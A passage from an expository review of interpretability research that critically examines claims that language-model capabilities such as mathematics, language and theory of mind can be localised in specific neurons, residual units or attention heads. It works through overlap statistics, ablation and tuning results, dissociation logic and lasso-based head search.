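| Code25K (programming) | 600 | 90.1% | 91.1% | 91.3% |
| Emotion (emotions in short texts) | 1,200 | 97.9% | 94.7% | 87.6% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 400 | 95.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

They compare the 96.4 per cent for GSM8K with the 37.3 per cent for facts and conclude that capabilities have locations and facts don't. But each list for a fact comes from one prompt, while each list for a capability comes from an average over hundreds of examples, and averaging alone can make an unstable measurement look stable.

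Psychologists have a formula for this effect, the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliable a test becomes when they make it longer. Suppose a neuron's score on one example is the sum of a steady part, which is the same for every example, and noise that varies from one example to the next. Reliability is the steady part's share of the variance between neurons. It also equals the correlation that researchers should expect between the scores from two separate sets of examples. Averaging over $n$ examples leaves the steady part alone and divides the variance of the noise by $n$. If the reliability with one example is $r_1$, then with $n$ examples it is

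$$r_n = \frac{n\,r_1}{1 + (n-1)\,r_1}.$$

Say that the reliability with one example is only 0.1, so that nine-tenths of the variation is noise. For 800 examples, the number in each half of the GSM8K data, the formula gives

$$r_{800} = \frac{800 \times 0.1}{1 + 799 \times 0.1} = \frac{80}{80.9} \approx 0.99.$$

With 10 examples the reliability would be 0.53, and with 100 it would be 0.92. Even if the starting value were 0.01, the reliability would reach 0.89 with 800 examples.

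This calculation illustrates how reliable the scores are. It doesn't recompute the overlap, which also depends on the threshold and on how many neurons score close to it, and the formula assumes that noise is independent across examples. But it shows that a difference as large as that between 37 and 96 per cent could arise even if facts and capabilities were equally localised. The steady part could also be anything the examples share, including their layout and the form of their answers.

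The overlap grows with the number of examples and then levels off, as Huang and colleagues show for three datasets in each of the three models, adding 50 or 100 examples at a time. They take this as a sign that part of a dataset is enough to find its neurons. That is true, but an average also levels off as noise cancels out. In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) measured something similar for individual weights in Llama 3.2 1B, comparing random samples of 1, 10, 100, 500 and 1,000 examples. With 100 or more examples, two samples shared about 95 per cent or more of the weights identified as specific to mathematics.

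However, a large sample doesn't guarantee a stable list. Cavus and colleagues started with 2,000 questions from each dataset and discarded those the model answered inconsistently. They repeated their search on resampled data and compared the lists by dividing the number of shared neurons by the number that appeared on at least one list. The result was only 0.45 to 0.69, compared with 0.93 for Huang and colleagues' two GSM8K lists in Llama2-7B. The difference probably comes from the selection method. Cavus and colleagues trained a classifier to use as few neurons as possible, so when several neurons carry nearly the same information, it selects one more or less arbitrarily. Huang and colleagues score each neuron separately, so similar neurons can all be selected.

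Some evidence suggests that averaging helps locate facts. When Chen and colleagues averaged the scores, they found neurons that matter for several wordings of the same fact. They call the assumption that a fact sits in a few neurons too rigid, which is a weaker claim than saying that facts can't be localised.

Huang and colleagues' own comparison of methods also reports the neurons' impact on performance, which is how much better they do than the best of several random sets. Capability neurons score 20.0 and knowledge neurons 11.4. These figures come from different tests, so their ratio means little, but knowledge neurons did beat the best random set.

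### Tuning the located neurons

The neurons on a stable list could still have no particular connection to mathematics. To show that the located neurons carry capabilities, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on GSM8K, Emotion and Code25K in three ways. They tuned only the located neurons, tuned only the same number of random neurons, or set the located neurons' parameters to zero and tuned all the others. The table gives accuracy in per cent after ten passes through the training data.

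| What they tuned | Llama2-7B: GSM8K | Llama2-7B: Emotion | Llama2-7B: Code25K | GPT-J: GSM8K | GPT-J: Emotion | GPT-J: Code25K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 5.3 | 15.0 | 53.1 | 25.7 | 28.5 | 51.1 |
| Located neurons | 25.8 | 44.9 | 55.7 | 27.4 | 48.6 | 52.5 |
| Everything except the located neurons | 25.1 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 32.0 | 38.7 | 48.5 |

Tuning about 0.15 per cent of the neurons worked roughly as well as tuning the other 99.85 per cent, and nearly always better than tuning random ones. This is useful for fine-tuning a model with fewer resources. But like Panigrahi and colleagues' grafts, it shows where training can add a skill, not necessarily where the model stores it.

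The bottom row is harder to reconcile with the idea that these neurons hold the capability. GPT-J scored 32.0 per cent on GSM8K when it was trained with its "mathematics neurons" switched off, and 27.4 per cent when those neurons were tuned. After one pass, tuning them had been slightly better, at 24.8 against 23.3 per cent. The comparison is uneven because one condition can adjust far more parameters than the other, but it shows that the model can learn whatever the GSM8K training teaches without these neurons.

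Tuning the located neurons may not teach the model much mathematics. Huang and colleagues remark that the mathematics datasets also require some skill at multiple choice. If the questions had four options, guessing would score about 25 per cent, and most of the GSM8K scores are close to that. Tuning the located neurons in Llama2-7B gave 24.5 per cent after one pass and 25.8 per cent after ten. Under the looser threshold of $\sigma = 3$, tuning random neurons gave 24.3 per cent after five passes. If so, the clearest sign of mathematical skill in the table is the 32.0 per cent from the model without its located neurons.

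The tests across datasets also suggest that tuning can raise scores by teaching a model to reply in a form that the scoring program accepts. Tuning GSM8K's neurons in Llama2-7B raised accuracy on GSM8K by 25 percentage points. Tuning Emotion's neurons raised it by 24 points, although training to recognise emotions teaches no mathematics. In GPT-J, tuning GSM8K's neurons raised accuracy on film reviews by 51 points, nearly twice the gain on GSM8K itself, and a model is unlikely to learn about films from school mathematics.

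Huang and colleagues count some of these gains as a success. On datasets that the training didn't include, tuning the located neurons in Llama2-7B improved accuracy by an average of 11.2 points, compared with 3.2 for random neurons. They also say in their slides that changing the neurons has little impact on other types of dataset. These claims can't both support the same conclusion, because if tuning the neurons for one subject improves performance on several others, the neurons are probably not specific to that subject.

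### Erasing them

In the erasure tests, Huang and colleagues set the located neurons to zero in untuned models. The table gives the change in Llama2-7B's accuracy in percentage points.

| Neurons erased | GSM8K | MetaMath | Emotion | IMDB | Code25K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K's | 0 | 0 | −16 | −37 | −4.2 |
| Emotion's | 0 | 0.05 | −14 | −36 | −5.8 |
| Code25K's | 0 | 0.15 | −16 | −2.6 | −8.0 |

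Llama2-7B scored 0.00 per cent on GSM8K before any erasure, so this experiment can't show a loss of mathematical ability. Llama2-13B started at 0.38 per cent, so its score could barely fall. The paper's best-known result is about mathematics neurons, but its erasure tests provide no evidence that those neurons are necessary for mathematics.

Erasing the same number of random neurons changed Llama2-7B's scores by no more than a quarter of a point, so the selected neurons do affect performance. But the losses didn't match the datasets the neurons were selected for. Erasing GSM8K's neurons cost 16 points on Emotion, while erasing Emotion's own neurons cost 14. The model started at 17.6 per cent on Emotion, so erasing any of the three lists of neurons removed most of its score. Scores on film reviews were also almost the same whether the researchers erased the neurons for mathematics or those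 for emotions.

Programming looks more specific. Erasing Code25K's neurons hurt performance on Code25K more than erasing any other task's neurons did, and it spared the film reviews. In Llama2-13B, it lowered the Code25K score by 28 points, compared with 4.3 for GSM8K's neurons and 6.7 for Emotion's. But it also lowered the Emotion score by 32 points, more than the 27 points lost by erasing Emotion's own neurons. Erasing GSM8K's neurons in this model raised accuracy on film reviews by 36 points, which has no obvious explanation.

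### Two datasets for the same ability

If the located neurons belong to a capability, datasets that call on the same capability should share more of them than datasets that don't. Huang and colleagues include two pairs that can test this in Llama2-7B. GSM8K and MetaMath share 92 per cent of their located neurons, but this is weak evidence because the two datasets are so similar. MetaMath's creators produced its questions by rewriting those in GSM8K and one other collection.

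Emotion and IMDB make a better test, because they contain different kinds of text but both require judging feeling. They share 43 per cent of their neurons. Emotion shares nearly as many with two maths datasets, 40 per cent with GSM8K and 41 per cent with MetaMath, and IMDB shares 42 per cent with GSM8K. Knowing that two datasets are both about sentiment is therefore almost no help in predicting how many neurons they will share.

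Huang and colleagues say the neurons located for GSM8K and Emotion overlap heavily because both tasks require reading comprehension and multiple-choice skills, as well as skills specific to each. They describe the located neurons as a "collection of capabilities". This interpretation is sensible, but it greatly weakens the original claim. The method doesn't separate mathematics from comprehension and answer selection, so it doesn't locate mathematics.

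A different explanation is that many of the shared neurons serve almost everything the model does. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for such neurons on purpose. They used one prompt each for general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual tasks, and kept only the units that were among the most active on all four. (Their units include rows and columns of the attention matrices as well as MLP neurons.) They call these keystone neurons. By construction, the search favours no capability, yet its results look much like Huang and colleagues' evidence:

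- **Overlap.** When Ji and colleagues repeated the search with five separate groups of prompts, the lists shared between 74 and 97 per cent of their units, depending on the model.
- **Erasing.** Switching off 90 of the 1.2 million units in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reduced accuracy to zero on all four benchmarks, whereas switching off 90 random ones changed it by at most 2.2 percentage points.
- **Tuning.** After tuning on 10,000 mathematics examples, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 50.3 per cent on GSM8K if only the keystone neurons had changed and 45.0 per cent if the whole model had. It started at 29.3 per cent.

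Tuning the same kind of units also made the models better at judging whether a conversation was safe. A researcher who had tested the units only on mathematics might well have called them mathematics neurons. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin et al., 2026) reports a similar collapse in models with about 70 billion parameters, where masking one critical set of neurons reduced scores to zero on seven benchmarks, including ones for mathematics, programming and factual questions.

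It is unclear whether these are the same neurons that Huang and colleagues found. Ji and colleagues chose theirs by activation, which can be a poor guide to attribution, and erasing Huang and colleagues' neurons left much of the score on Code25K intact. But the comparison shows that high overlap, damage from erasure and gains from tuning can occur together without a specific capability.

### The case for capability neurons

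Huang and colleagues could reply that averaging is the right way to look for a capability, because a capability is what many different problems have in common and one problem can't reveal it. Averaging is meant to cancel out what is peculiar to each problem. This is a good argument for averaging, but it doesn't justify comparing an average over mathematics problems with a single prompt for a fact. The different wordings of a fact also have something in common that one wording can't reveal.

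The list for Code25K shares only 13 to 15 per cent of its neurons with the lists for the other four datasets, so at least some of the neurons depend on the kind of data. It is less clear whether they are tied to the ability to program or to the look of program text.

The best defence comes from Christ and colleagues, whose method, MathNeuro, removes the general part that Huang and colleagues leave in. It scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of its input and summing over mathematics examples, then lists the highest-scoring weights in each layer. It does the same with examples of reading comprehension or general knowledge, and drops from the mathematics list every weight that appears on both.

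Without this subtraction, setting the top mathematics weights to zero destroyed the models' performance on everything. With it, Christ and colleagues could eliminate performance on GSM8K in five models with one to eight billion parameters, while harming the other tasks about as much as removing random weights did. Performance also fell on three mathematics datasets not used in the search, but was mostly unaffected on five tests of language and everyday reasoning. One of the mathematics datasets, MathQA, is multiple choice, so an inability to write out long solutions can't fully explain the drop.

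The search still isolated mathematics better than the alternatives when it used a single mathematics problem and a single example of something else, so the result doesn't depend entirely on averaging. However, removing the weights it found harmed other tasks more than when it used 500 examples.

This supports the idea that something specific to mathematics can be separated from the rest of a model, but it isn't what Huang and colleagues claim. The units are individual weights. In Llama 3.2 1B, they make up 1.5 to 1.8 per cent of the parameters and are spread fairly evenly through its layers. Christ and colleagues tried eight sizes for the initial list and reported the one that worked best.

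### An experiment that would settle the comparison

Researchers could test the contrast between facts and capabilities by applying the same amount of averaging to both. The table shows what is missing. Both figures are for GPT-J.

| Prompts | One prompt on each side | Average of 800 on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Wordings of one fact | 37.3% | not tested |
| School mathematics problems | not tested | 95.7% |
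| Unrelated prompts from many sources | not tested | not tested |

To fill in the top row, researchers would write 1,600 wordings of a fact, split them at random and average the scores for each half. They would have to use the same threshold throughout, because the existing figures compare lists of about 15 neurons with lists of nearly 1,300. They would also need to repeat this for many facts, including several with the same answer, so that they could check whether a list for Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue contains only neurons that make the word "French" more likely.

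If the lists for facts also overlapped by around 95 per cent, the contrast would disappear. If their overlap levelled off well below that while the overlap for mathematics kept rising, Huang and colleagues would be right that facts and capabilities differ. The left-hand column would provide a further check. If two single mathematics problems shared fewer neurons than two wordings of a fact, facts would be more localised than mathematics for the same amount of data.

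The bottom row matters just as much. It gives the overlap between two random halves of a mixture of recipes, poems, sums and news reports, which share no capability beyond handling text. If the neurons found for the two halves also overlapped by 95 per cent, a high overlap would show only that the sample was large enough to measure an average accurately.

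## Does switching off the located units remove one ability and spare the rest?

When Huang and colleagues erased neurons found with one dataset, they often damaged performance on other datasets, so the effects were not very specific. Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when they infer what a part of the brain does from a patient's injury, and several teams have applied neuropsychological methods to language models. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), for example, switches off parts of a model and sorts its errors into categories based on those for aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage.

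### Single and double dissociation

In a single dissociation, damage impairs one ability and spares another. A double dissociation adds a second case with the opposite pattern. The accuracies in this table are invented:

| Units switched off | Arithmetic | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Set A | 30% | 78% |
| Set B | 77% | 35% |

The result for set A alone doesn't show that these units are specific to arithmetic, because arithmetic may just be the more fragile test. If both tests depend on a shared ability, such as keeping track of earlier words, and arithmetic depends on it more, slight damage to that ability could produce the same result.

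If reading and arithmetic depended only on one shared resource, damage that lowered reading to 35 per cent would also lower arithmetic to 30 per cent or less. For set B, arithmetic stays at 77 per cent, so the two tests must depend on at least partly different things.

A double dissociation doesn't show what each set of units does or how many units the two abilities share. If the arithmetic test requires written working and the reading test requires choosing a letter, sets A and B might be needed for these two ways of answering rather than for arithmetic and reading. The two abilities could also share most of their units and differ in only a few.

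### A language network

*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from brain imaging. Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain by comparing its activity when the person reads sentences and when they read strings of made-up words. Patients with damage confined to these areas have serious difficulties with language, but can still largely do arithmetic and reason about what other people believe.

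The researchers gave the same material to language models, using 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. They scored each unit with a t-value, which divides the difference between its average activations by the uncertainty in that difference:

$$t = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{sentences}} - \bar{a}_{\text{non-words}}}{\sqrt{s^2_{\text{sentences}}/240 + s^2_{\text{non-words}}/240}}.$$

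Here $\bar{a}$ is the average activation and $s^2$ its variance. They then set the units with the highest t-values to zero, starting with 0.125 per cent of all units and going up to 1 per cent.

Each of these units is a single number in the output of a transformer block (the residual stream at that depth), not an MLP neuron. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 blocks with 4,096 such numbers each, or 131,072 units, so 1 per cent is 1,310 units. Setting one to zero erases everything the earlier layers added to that coordinate, so it is a blunter intervention than switching off an MLP neuron.

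The table gives the average percentage score on two grammar tests and one test of general language understanding for five of the ten models.

| Model | Intact | 0.125% of units off, most language-selective | 1% off, most language-selective | 1% off, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct | 77.7 | 54.9 | 41.0 | 76.0 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 75.8 | 69.3 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
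| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 75.4 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
| GPT2-XL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 68.8 |

The selected units matter much more than random ones, although the smallest ablation did little to some models. With 1 per cent of units switched off, six of the ten models scored between 48 and 57 per cent on BLiMP, where guessing gives 50 per cent. When AlKhamissi and colleagues gave Mistral-7B the words "The quick brown fox", it kept repeating "fool".

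The units also responded less to arithmetic, computer code and random characters than to sentences, but this only shows what activates them. To show a dissociation, the researchers would have to switch the units off and find that the model could still do arithmetic. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show this with these models, because a model without the units no longer understands its input and so fails any task presented in words. A patient with aphasia can be tested with a written sum or a picture, but these models receive everything as text.

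The contrast between sentences and non-words may be part of the problem. The two differ in vocabulary, grammar and meaning, so the search probably finds units that the model needs for any meaningful text. Those units need not be specific to language as opposed to reasoning.

### Reasoning and social understanding

AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same approach to look for model counterparts of two other networks known from brain imaging. The multiple demand network is more active when a person works on harder problems, so they compared sums with numbers between 100 and 200 to sums with numbers up to 20. The theory of mind network helps a person work out what someone believes or wants, so they compared ten stories about a person's false belief to ten about an outdated photograph or other record.

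They switched off 1 per cent of units in ten models and tested the first network on multiple-choice mathematics questions. They expected larger losses on harder questions and reported this pattern in three models, including Phi-3.5. Their detailed figures don't support this for Phi-3.5, which lost 14.0 percentage points on the easiest questions and 4.6 on the hardest. Its accuracy had less room to fall on the hardest questions, where it started at 32 per cent and guessing would give 25. In Qwen2.5-3B, switching off random units did as much damage as switching off the selected ones.

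The results for theory of mind also varied. The table gives the percentage accuracy on questions about where a character with a false belief thinks an object is.

| Model | Intact | Theory-of-mind units off | Random units off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 79.2 | 64.1 | 69.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.0 | 64.5 | 76.6 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct | 50.7 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 81.8 | 77.1 | 46.9 |

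In Phi-3.5, both ablations also raised accuracy on true beliefs, from 86 per cent to at least 97. The damaged model was probably just naming the object's current location more often, which is the right answer when the character saw the object move.

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated these two searches in 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They switched off the 1 per cent of units with the highest t-values, the 1 per cent with the lowest, or a random 1 per cent, and used three tests for each ability. The top units did not do significantly more damage than the controls on any test. On one set of mathematics questions, the bottom units did significantly more damage than either other group.

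The result for the bottom units is less strange than it seems, because a very low t-value means that a unit responds more to easy sums than to hard ones, and such a unit could well take part in arithmetic. Jamaa and colleagues treat these units as the least involved in the task, but units with t-values near zero would have been a better control. The comparison with random units doesn't have this problem, though, and the top units did no better there.

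They also switched off the mathematics units and gave the models the theory-of-mind tests. On all three tests, this reduced accuracy more than switching off the theory-of-mind units did, so the method didn't show even a single dissociation in favour of theory of mind. One possible reason is that the theory-of-mind units were identified from only ten stories of each kind, compared with 100 sums, which makes their ranking much noisier. The contrast for mathematics is also crude, because hard and easy sums differ in the size of their numbers as well as in difficulty.

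More and better material seems to help a little. For *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,400 new stories with the help of GPT-5 and searched for theory-of-mind units in 20 models. Their control units had t-values close to zero. Switching off the theory-of-mind units lowered performance on tests of theory of mind and of pragmatics, which means understanding what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. It did not reliably lower performance on tests of grammar or sentence meaning.

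However, switching off the control units caused most of the same damage. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, switching off the selected units had an effect of 0.25 on theory-of-mind tests, only 0.06 more than the control units. The models also became worse at entity tracking, which means keeping track of where objects are as they move during a story. Many stories about false beliefs involve an object that someone moves while a character is away, so the units may support this simpler ability. Tsvilodub and colleagues also could not show that the damage to pragmatics was greater than the damage to language.

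### Selective units and important units

These searches choose units by how differently they respond to two kinds of text, and then hope that the model depends on those units. Researchers studying image recognition had already found that this doesn't follow. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective each unit is for one class of image, such as cats:

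$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}.$$

In this formula, $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average activation for all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8.

They then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network became. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In networks that recognise small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. A network can still recognise cats well after losing a unit that responds only to cats.

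*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) argued in reply that overall accuracy can hide specific damage. In a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, switching off a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 per cent for youth hostels and 15 per cent for bedrooms. A unit's selectivity predicted the damage to the worst-affected class fairly well, but was a poor predictor of the overall damage.

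Looking only at the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the effect, since some class will always do badly by chance. However, the classes whose accuracy fell most usually matched what the unit responded to. For example, after Zhou and colleagues switched off a unit that responded to waterfalls, accuracy on waterfalls fell by 50 per cent.

A unit can also look unimportant when ablated alone because other units carry the same information, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out. Leavitt and Morcos avoided this problem by penalising selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that the networks didn't need to learn selective units, and that such units sometimes made the networks perform worse.

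Language models are different networks with different tasks, so these figures don't carry over directly. But the exchange suggests one reason the searches for reasoning and theory of mind may have failed. The overall score on a benchmark that mixes many kinds of problem could hide a large effect on a few of them, just as overall accuracy hid the effect on bedrooms.

### Subtracting what other tasks need

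A more direct way to make an ablation specific is to remove general-purpose units from the list first, as Christ and colleagues' MathNeuro does:

$$T_{\text{maths}} = \mathrm{Top}_K(\text{maths}) \setminus \mathrm{Top}_K(\text{other task}).$$

Suppose a weight of 0.5 receives an input of size 4 on a mathematics problem and 1 on a reading question, so its scores (weight times input) are 2 and 0.5. A weight of 2 receives an input of size 3 on both, so it scores 6 on each. If a score of 1 qualifies a weight for either list, both weights are on the mathematics list, but subtracting the reading list removes the weight of 2 because it is on that list too.

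Setting the remaining weights to zero mainly harmed mathematics, and Christ and colleagues saw the same pattern when they read the answers. Llama 3.2 1B wrote an incoherent solution to a mathematics problem but still answered questions about reading and general knowledge in coherent English.

Christ and colleagues then strengthened the weights instead, multiplying them by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the largest model. They report that this improved performance by 4 to 17 per cent on GSM8K and by 5 to 35 per cent on MATH, a harder dataset, and hardly changed other abilities. These gains are weaker evidence of location than the losses, because strengthening random weights sometimes helped too.

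These results show a clear but single dissociation. A double dissociation would also require a list of reading weights, with the mathematics weights subtracted, whose removal harms reading and leaves mathematics intact. Bare sums would test the mathematics better than word problems, which the model has to read.

### General damage that looks specific

With that half missing, we need to know whether mathematics is simply easier to break than other abilities. Some of the best evidence comes from Ji and colleagues' work on keystone neurons, the few units whose removal reduces a model's scores to zero in every subject. As a control, they switched off increasing numbers of random units in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent.

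| Random units switched off | General knowledge | Mathematics | School mathematics in other languages | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.3 | 49.6 | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| 4,288 | 69.8 | 40.4 | 66.6 | 49.7 |
| 8,576 | 57.9 | 22.0 | 48.0 | 32.0 |
| 11,392 | 51.8 | 10.6 | 34.0 | 34.9 |
| 43,136 | 21.4 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |

Removing 4,288 randomly chosen units lowered the model's mathematics score by about a fifth and barely affected its general knowledge. In Qwen3-8B, switching off 126 random units, the same number as the keystone neurons, lowered the mathematics score from 94.2 to 63.8 per cent, while general knowledge went from 82.1 to 82.4 per cent. A researcher who had found those 126 units with a mathematics dataset could have presented this result as strong evidence of mathematics neurons.

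The form of the answers probably explains much of this. The mathematics questions require a long worked solution, whereas the general knowledge questions require a choice between four letters. If a model gets each of 200 words right with a probability of 0.999, and any mistake ruins the solution, it succeeds 82 per cent of the time. If damage lowers the probability to 0.99, it succeeds only 13 per cent of the time. The same damage would hardly affect an answer of one letter. (Guessing also props up the general knowledge scores, but even the part above 25 per cent fell less steeply than mathematics.)

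Removing keystone neurons can also make general damage look like the loss of one ability, with far fewer units removed. These neurons are highly active on every kind of prompt, so a search for units that are highly active on mathematics problems is likely to include some of them. If removing them only partly damages the model, performance may drop first in mathematics.

The usual comparison with random units doesn't reveal this. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 90 keystone neurons among 1,245,184 units, so about 93 per cent of random sets of 1,000 units would contain none of them. Switching off the random sets would do little damage and switching off the "mathematics" set would do a lot, even if nothing in it were specific to mathematics.

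All four scores still fell to zero when Ji and colleagues replaced the keystone neurons' activations with their averages, so zero ablation doesn't explain the collapse. But a score of zero can exaggerate what the model has lost. In Qwen3-8B, removing the keystone neurons raised perplexity on ordinary web text only from 15.7 to 19.5, so the model could still predict text fairly well. It scored zero even on multiple-choice questions, so it had probably stopped giving usable answers, as Qwen3-14B did in Onami and colleagues' experiment. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by contrast, perplexity rose from 11.8 to 522, so that model lost much of its ability to predict text.

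MathNeuro is better protected against this problem than most methods. Its subtraction step should exclude many weights that every task relies on, and the loss of mathematics extended to a multiple-choice dataset. But its comparison with random weights doesn't fully rule the problem out, because random weights are less important on average than weights that score high for any task. A fairer control would be weights that rank equally high for a third task, such as translation, with the general ones subtracted in the same way.

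### Grammar without reasoning, and reasoning without grammar

Han and colleagues, who located MLP neurons by comparing nearly identical prompts, come closest to showing a double dissociation. Disabling the neurons for one language task lowered accuracy by 20.4 per cent on other language tasks but by less than 0.5 per cent on tasks in other domains.

Han and colleagues also examined what the models wrote. Without the neurons for language tasks, the models mostly kept their ability to reason but made mistakes in grammar and word forms. Without the neurons for physical reasoning, they reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. One ability being easier to damage than the other can't explain both results.

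This study switched off different units from AlKhamissi and colleagues, whose models could do nothing without their language units, so the two results need not conflict. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences with non-words, which finds the units a model needs to process meaningful text. Comparing a grammatical sentence with a slightly altered one instead finds the units that decide that particular detail, and a model can lose those and still understand a question about physics.

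Han and colleagues' intervention also removes less, because it swaps in activations from the paired prompt, which changes only what differs between the two prompts. A neuron that is equally active on both stays unchanged, even if the model needs it for every sum. So the very small effects on other domains don't show that the model can handle those domains without the language neurons. Setting the same neurons to zero, or to their average over ordinary text, would test whether it can.

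## Are capabilities better located in attention heads and circuits?

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues conclude that many capabilities depend on a few attention heads "rather than individual neurons". When they switched off five of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 78.5 to about 38 per cent, while its average score on four general tests fell by only one point.

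### Finding heads by regression

Bair and colleagues look for important heads by switching off random groups of them, recording the model's accuracy each time, and using regression to work out which heads were responsible for the losses. A more obvious method is to switch off each head in turn, leave off the one whose removal does the most damage, and repeat. Finding five heads this way in Llama 3.1 8B takes 5,120 evaluations of the model.

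Let $y$ be the list of accuracies from $M$ runs, and let $\Phi$ be a table with a 1 wherever a head was off in a run and a 0 wherever it was on. Lasso regression looks for the list of head effects $x$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{2M}\,\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x\rVert_1 .$$

The first term measures how badly the effects predict the accuracies, where $\beta_0$ represents the intact model's score. The second term penalizes the sum of the effects' absolute values, which pushes most of them to zero. The method assumes that only a few heads matter (sparsity) and that the effect of removing several heads is roughly the sum of their separate effects (additivity).

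Suppose a model has six heads, A to F, and scores 80 per cent when intact. Each head is off in two of four runs:

| Run | Heads off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 80% |
| 2 | A, D, E | 40% |
| 3 | B, D, F | 40% |
| 4 | C, E, F | 80% |

With six unknown effects and only four results, many answers fit. In one possible answer, removing D lowers the score by 40 points and removing any other head has no effect. In another, removing A, B, E or F lowers the score by 20 points each, removing C raises it by 40, and removing D has no effect. The absolute effects sum to 40 in the first case and 120 in the second. Lasso penalizes larger sums, so it selects D.

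Suppose instead that A and F can replace each other, so that the score falls to 40 only when both are off. None of the four runs turns both off, so all four score 80 and the method finds no important heads. For mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues used 100 runs, each with 2 per cent of the heads off. A particular head was therefore off in about two runs, and there was only about a 4 per cent chance that a particular pair was off together in at least one run.

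The method worked well even with only two runs per head. In one comparison, removing the five heads it found with 100 evaluations lowered the GSM8K score by 48.4 points, against 55.4 for the heads from the 5,120-evaluation search. The exact list of heads is less reliable. On average, only a third of the five heads it found were also in the top five when every head was tested separately. With 300 evaluations, the overlap rose to about half. Most of the drop came from two heads, which lowered the score by 35 points when removed alone, so the other three places on the list are partly noise.

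### What the model loses with five heads

Bair and colleagues tested mathematics with GSM8K, programming with MBPP, and rhyming and swearing with their own prompts. The table shows the points lost after they removed the five heads found for each ability. The last column shows the largest of the four average losses on the general tests, which cover sentence completion, yes-or-no reading questions, science and academic subjects.

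| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Swearing | Rhyming | Largest average loss on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.8 | 6.9 | 73.0 | 32.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.8 | 10.4 | 36.0 | 20.1 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.6 | 11.7 | 80.0 | 18.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 31.7 | 49.0 | 21.8 | 17.4 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5 | 34.9 | 61.2 | 27.7 | 3.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.3 | 36.0 | 32.6 | 30.1 | 2.6 |

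The averages hide some larger losses. Removing the rhyming heads from Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, cost 9.9 points on sentence completion.

The results for mathematics are the most convincing. In Llama 3.1 8B, setting the outputs of the heads found with GSM8K to zero lowered the score on a separate dataset of bare sums by 60.2 points, and doing the same to the heads found with bare sums lowered the GSM8K score by 37.2 points. Zeroing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 6 points and barely changed the score on the sums. The bare sums don't require a long written solution, so the fragility of long answers can't explain the loss on them. Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages lowered scores nearly as much as setting them to zero.

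This is better evidence than Huang and colleagues have for mathematics neurons, but the result doesn't hold in every model. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the GSM8K heads lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 32.9 to 10.1 per cent, but lowered accuracy on bare sums only from 51.7 to 49.7 per cent. The two searches in that model also found entirely different heads.

The heads also may not carry a capability. The two most important ones in Llama 3.1 8B are the head mentioned earlier, which tends to attend to the first number in a sum, and another that attends to the second. A model that can't move those numbers to the components that add them will fail at arithmetic even if those components are intact. So these heads may perform a small operation that arithmetic requires, which would also explain why removing them hurts performance on both datasets.

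The test for swearing has a similar problem. Bair and colleagues asked 12 questions, such as which swear words a parent should forbid, and counted the profanities in the replies. A model that became more inclined to refuse would use fewer profanities even if it had forgotten none. The heads might therefore support what Cloud and colleagues call a disposition, rather than knowledge of swear words.

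The results are also specific partly because Bair and colleagues filtered them. The search sometimes returned heads that affect many tasks, which they call universal heads, and they excluded these from the lists. Without one such head, in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K accuracy fell to about 1 per cent and both programming scores fell to zero. On mathematics problems, the model repeated a sentence from its working, and it answered every MBPP question with the same function for testing whether a number is prime. Even this head isn't quite universal, since rhyming and swearing hardly changed.

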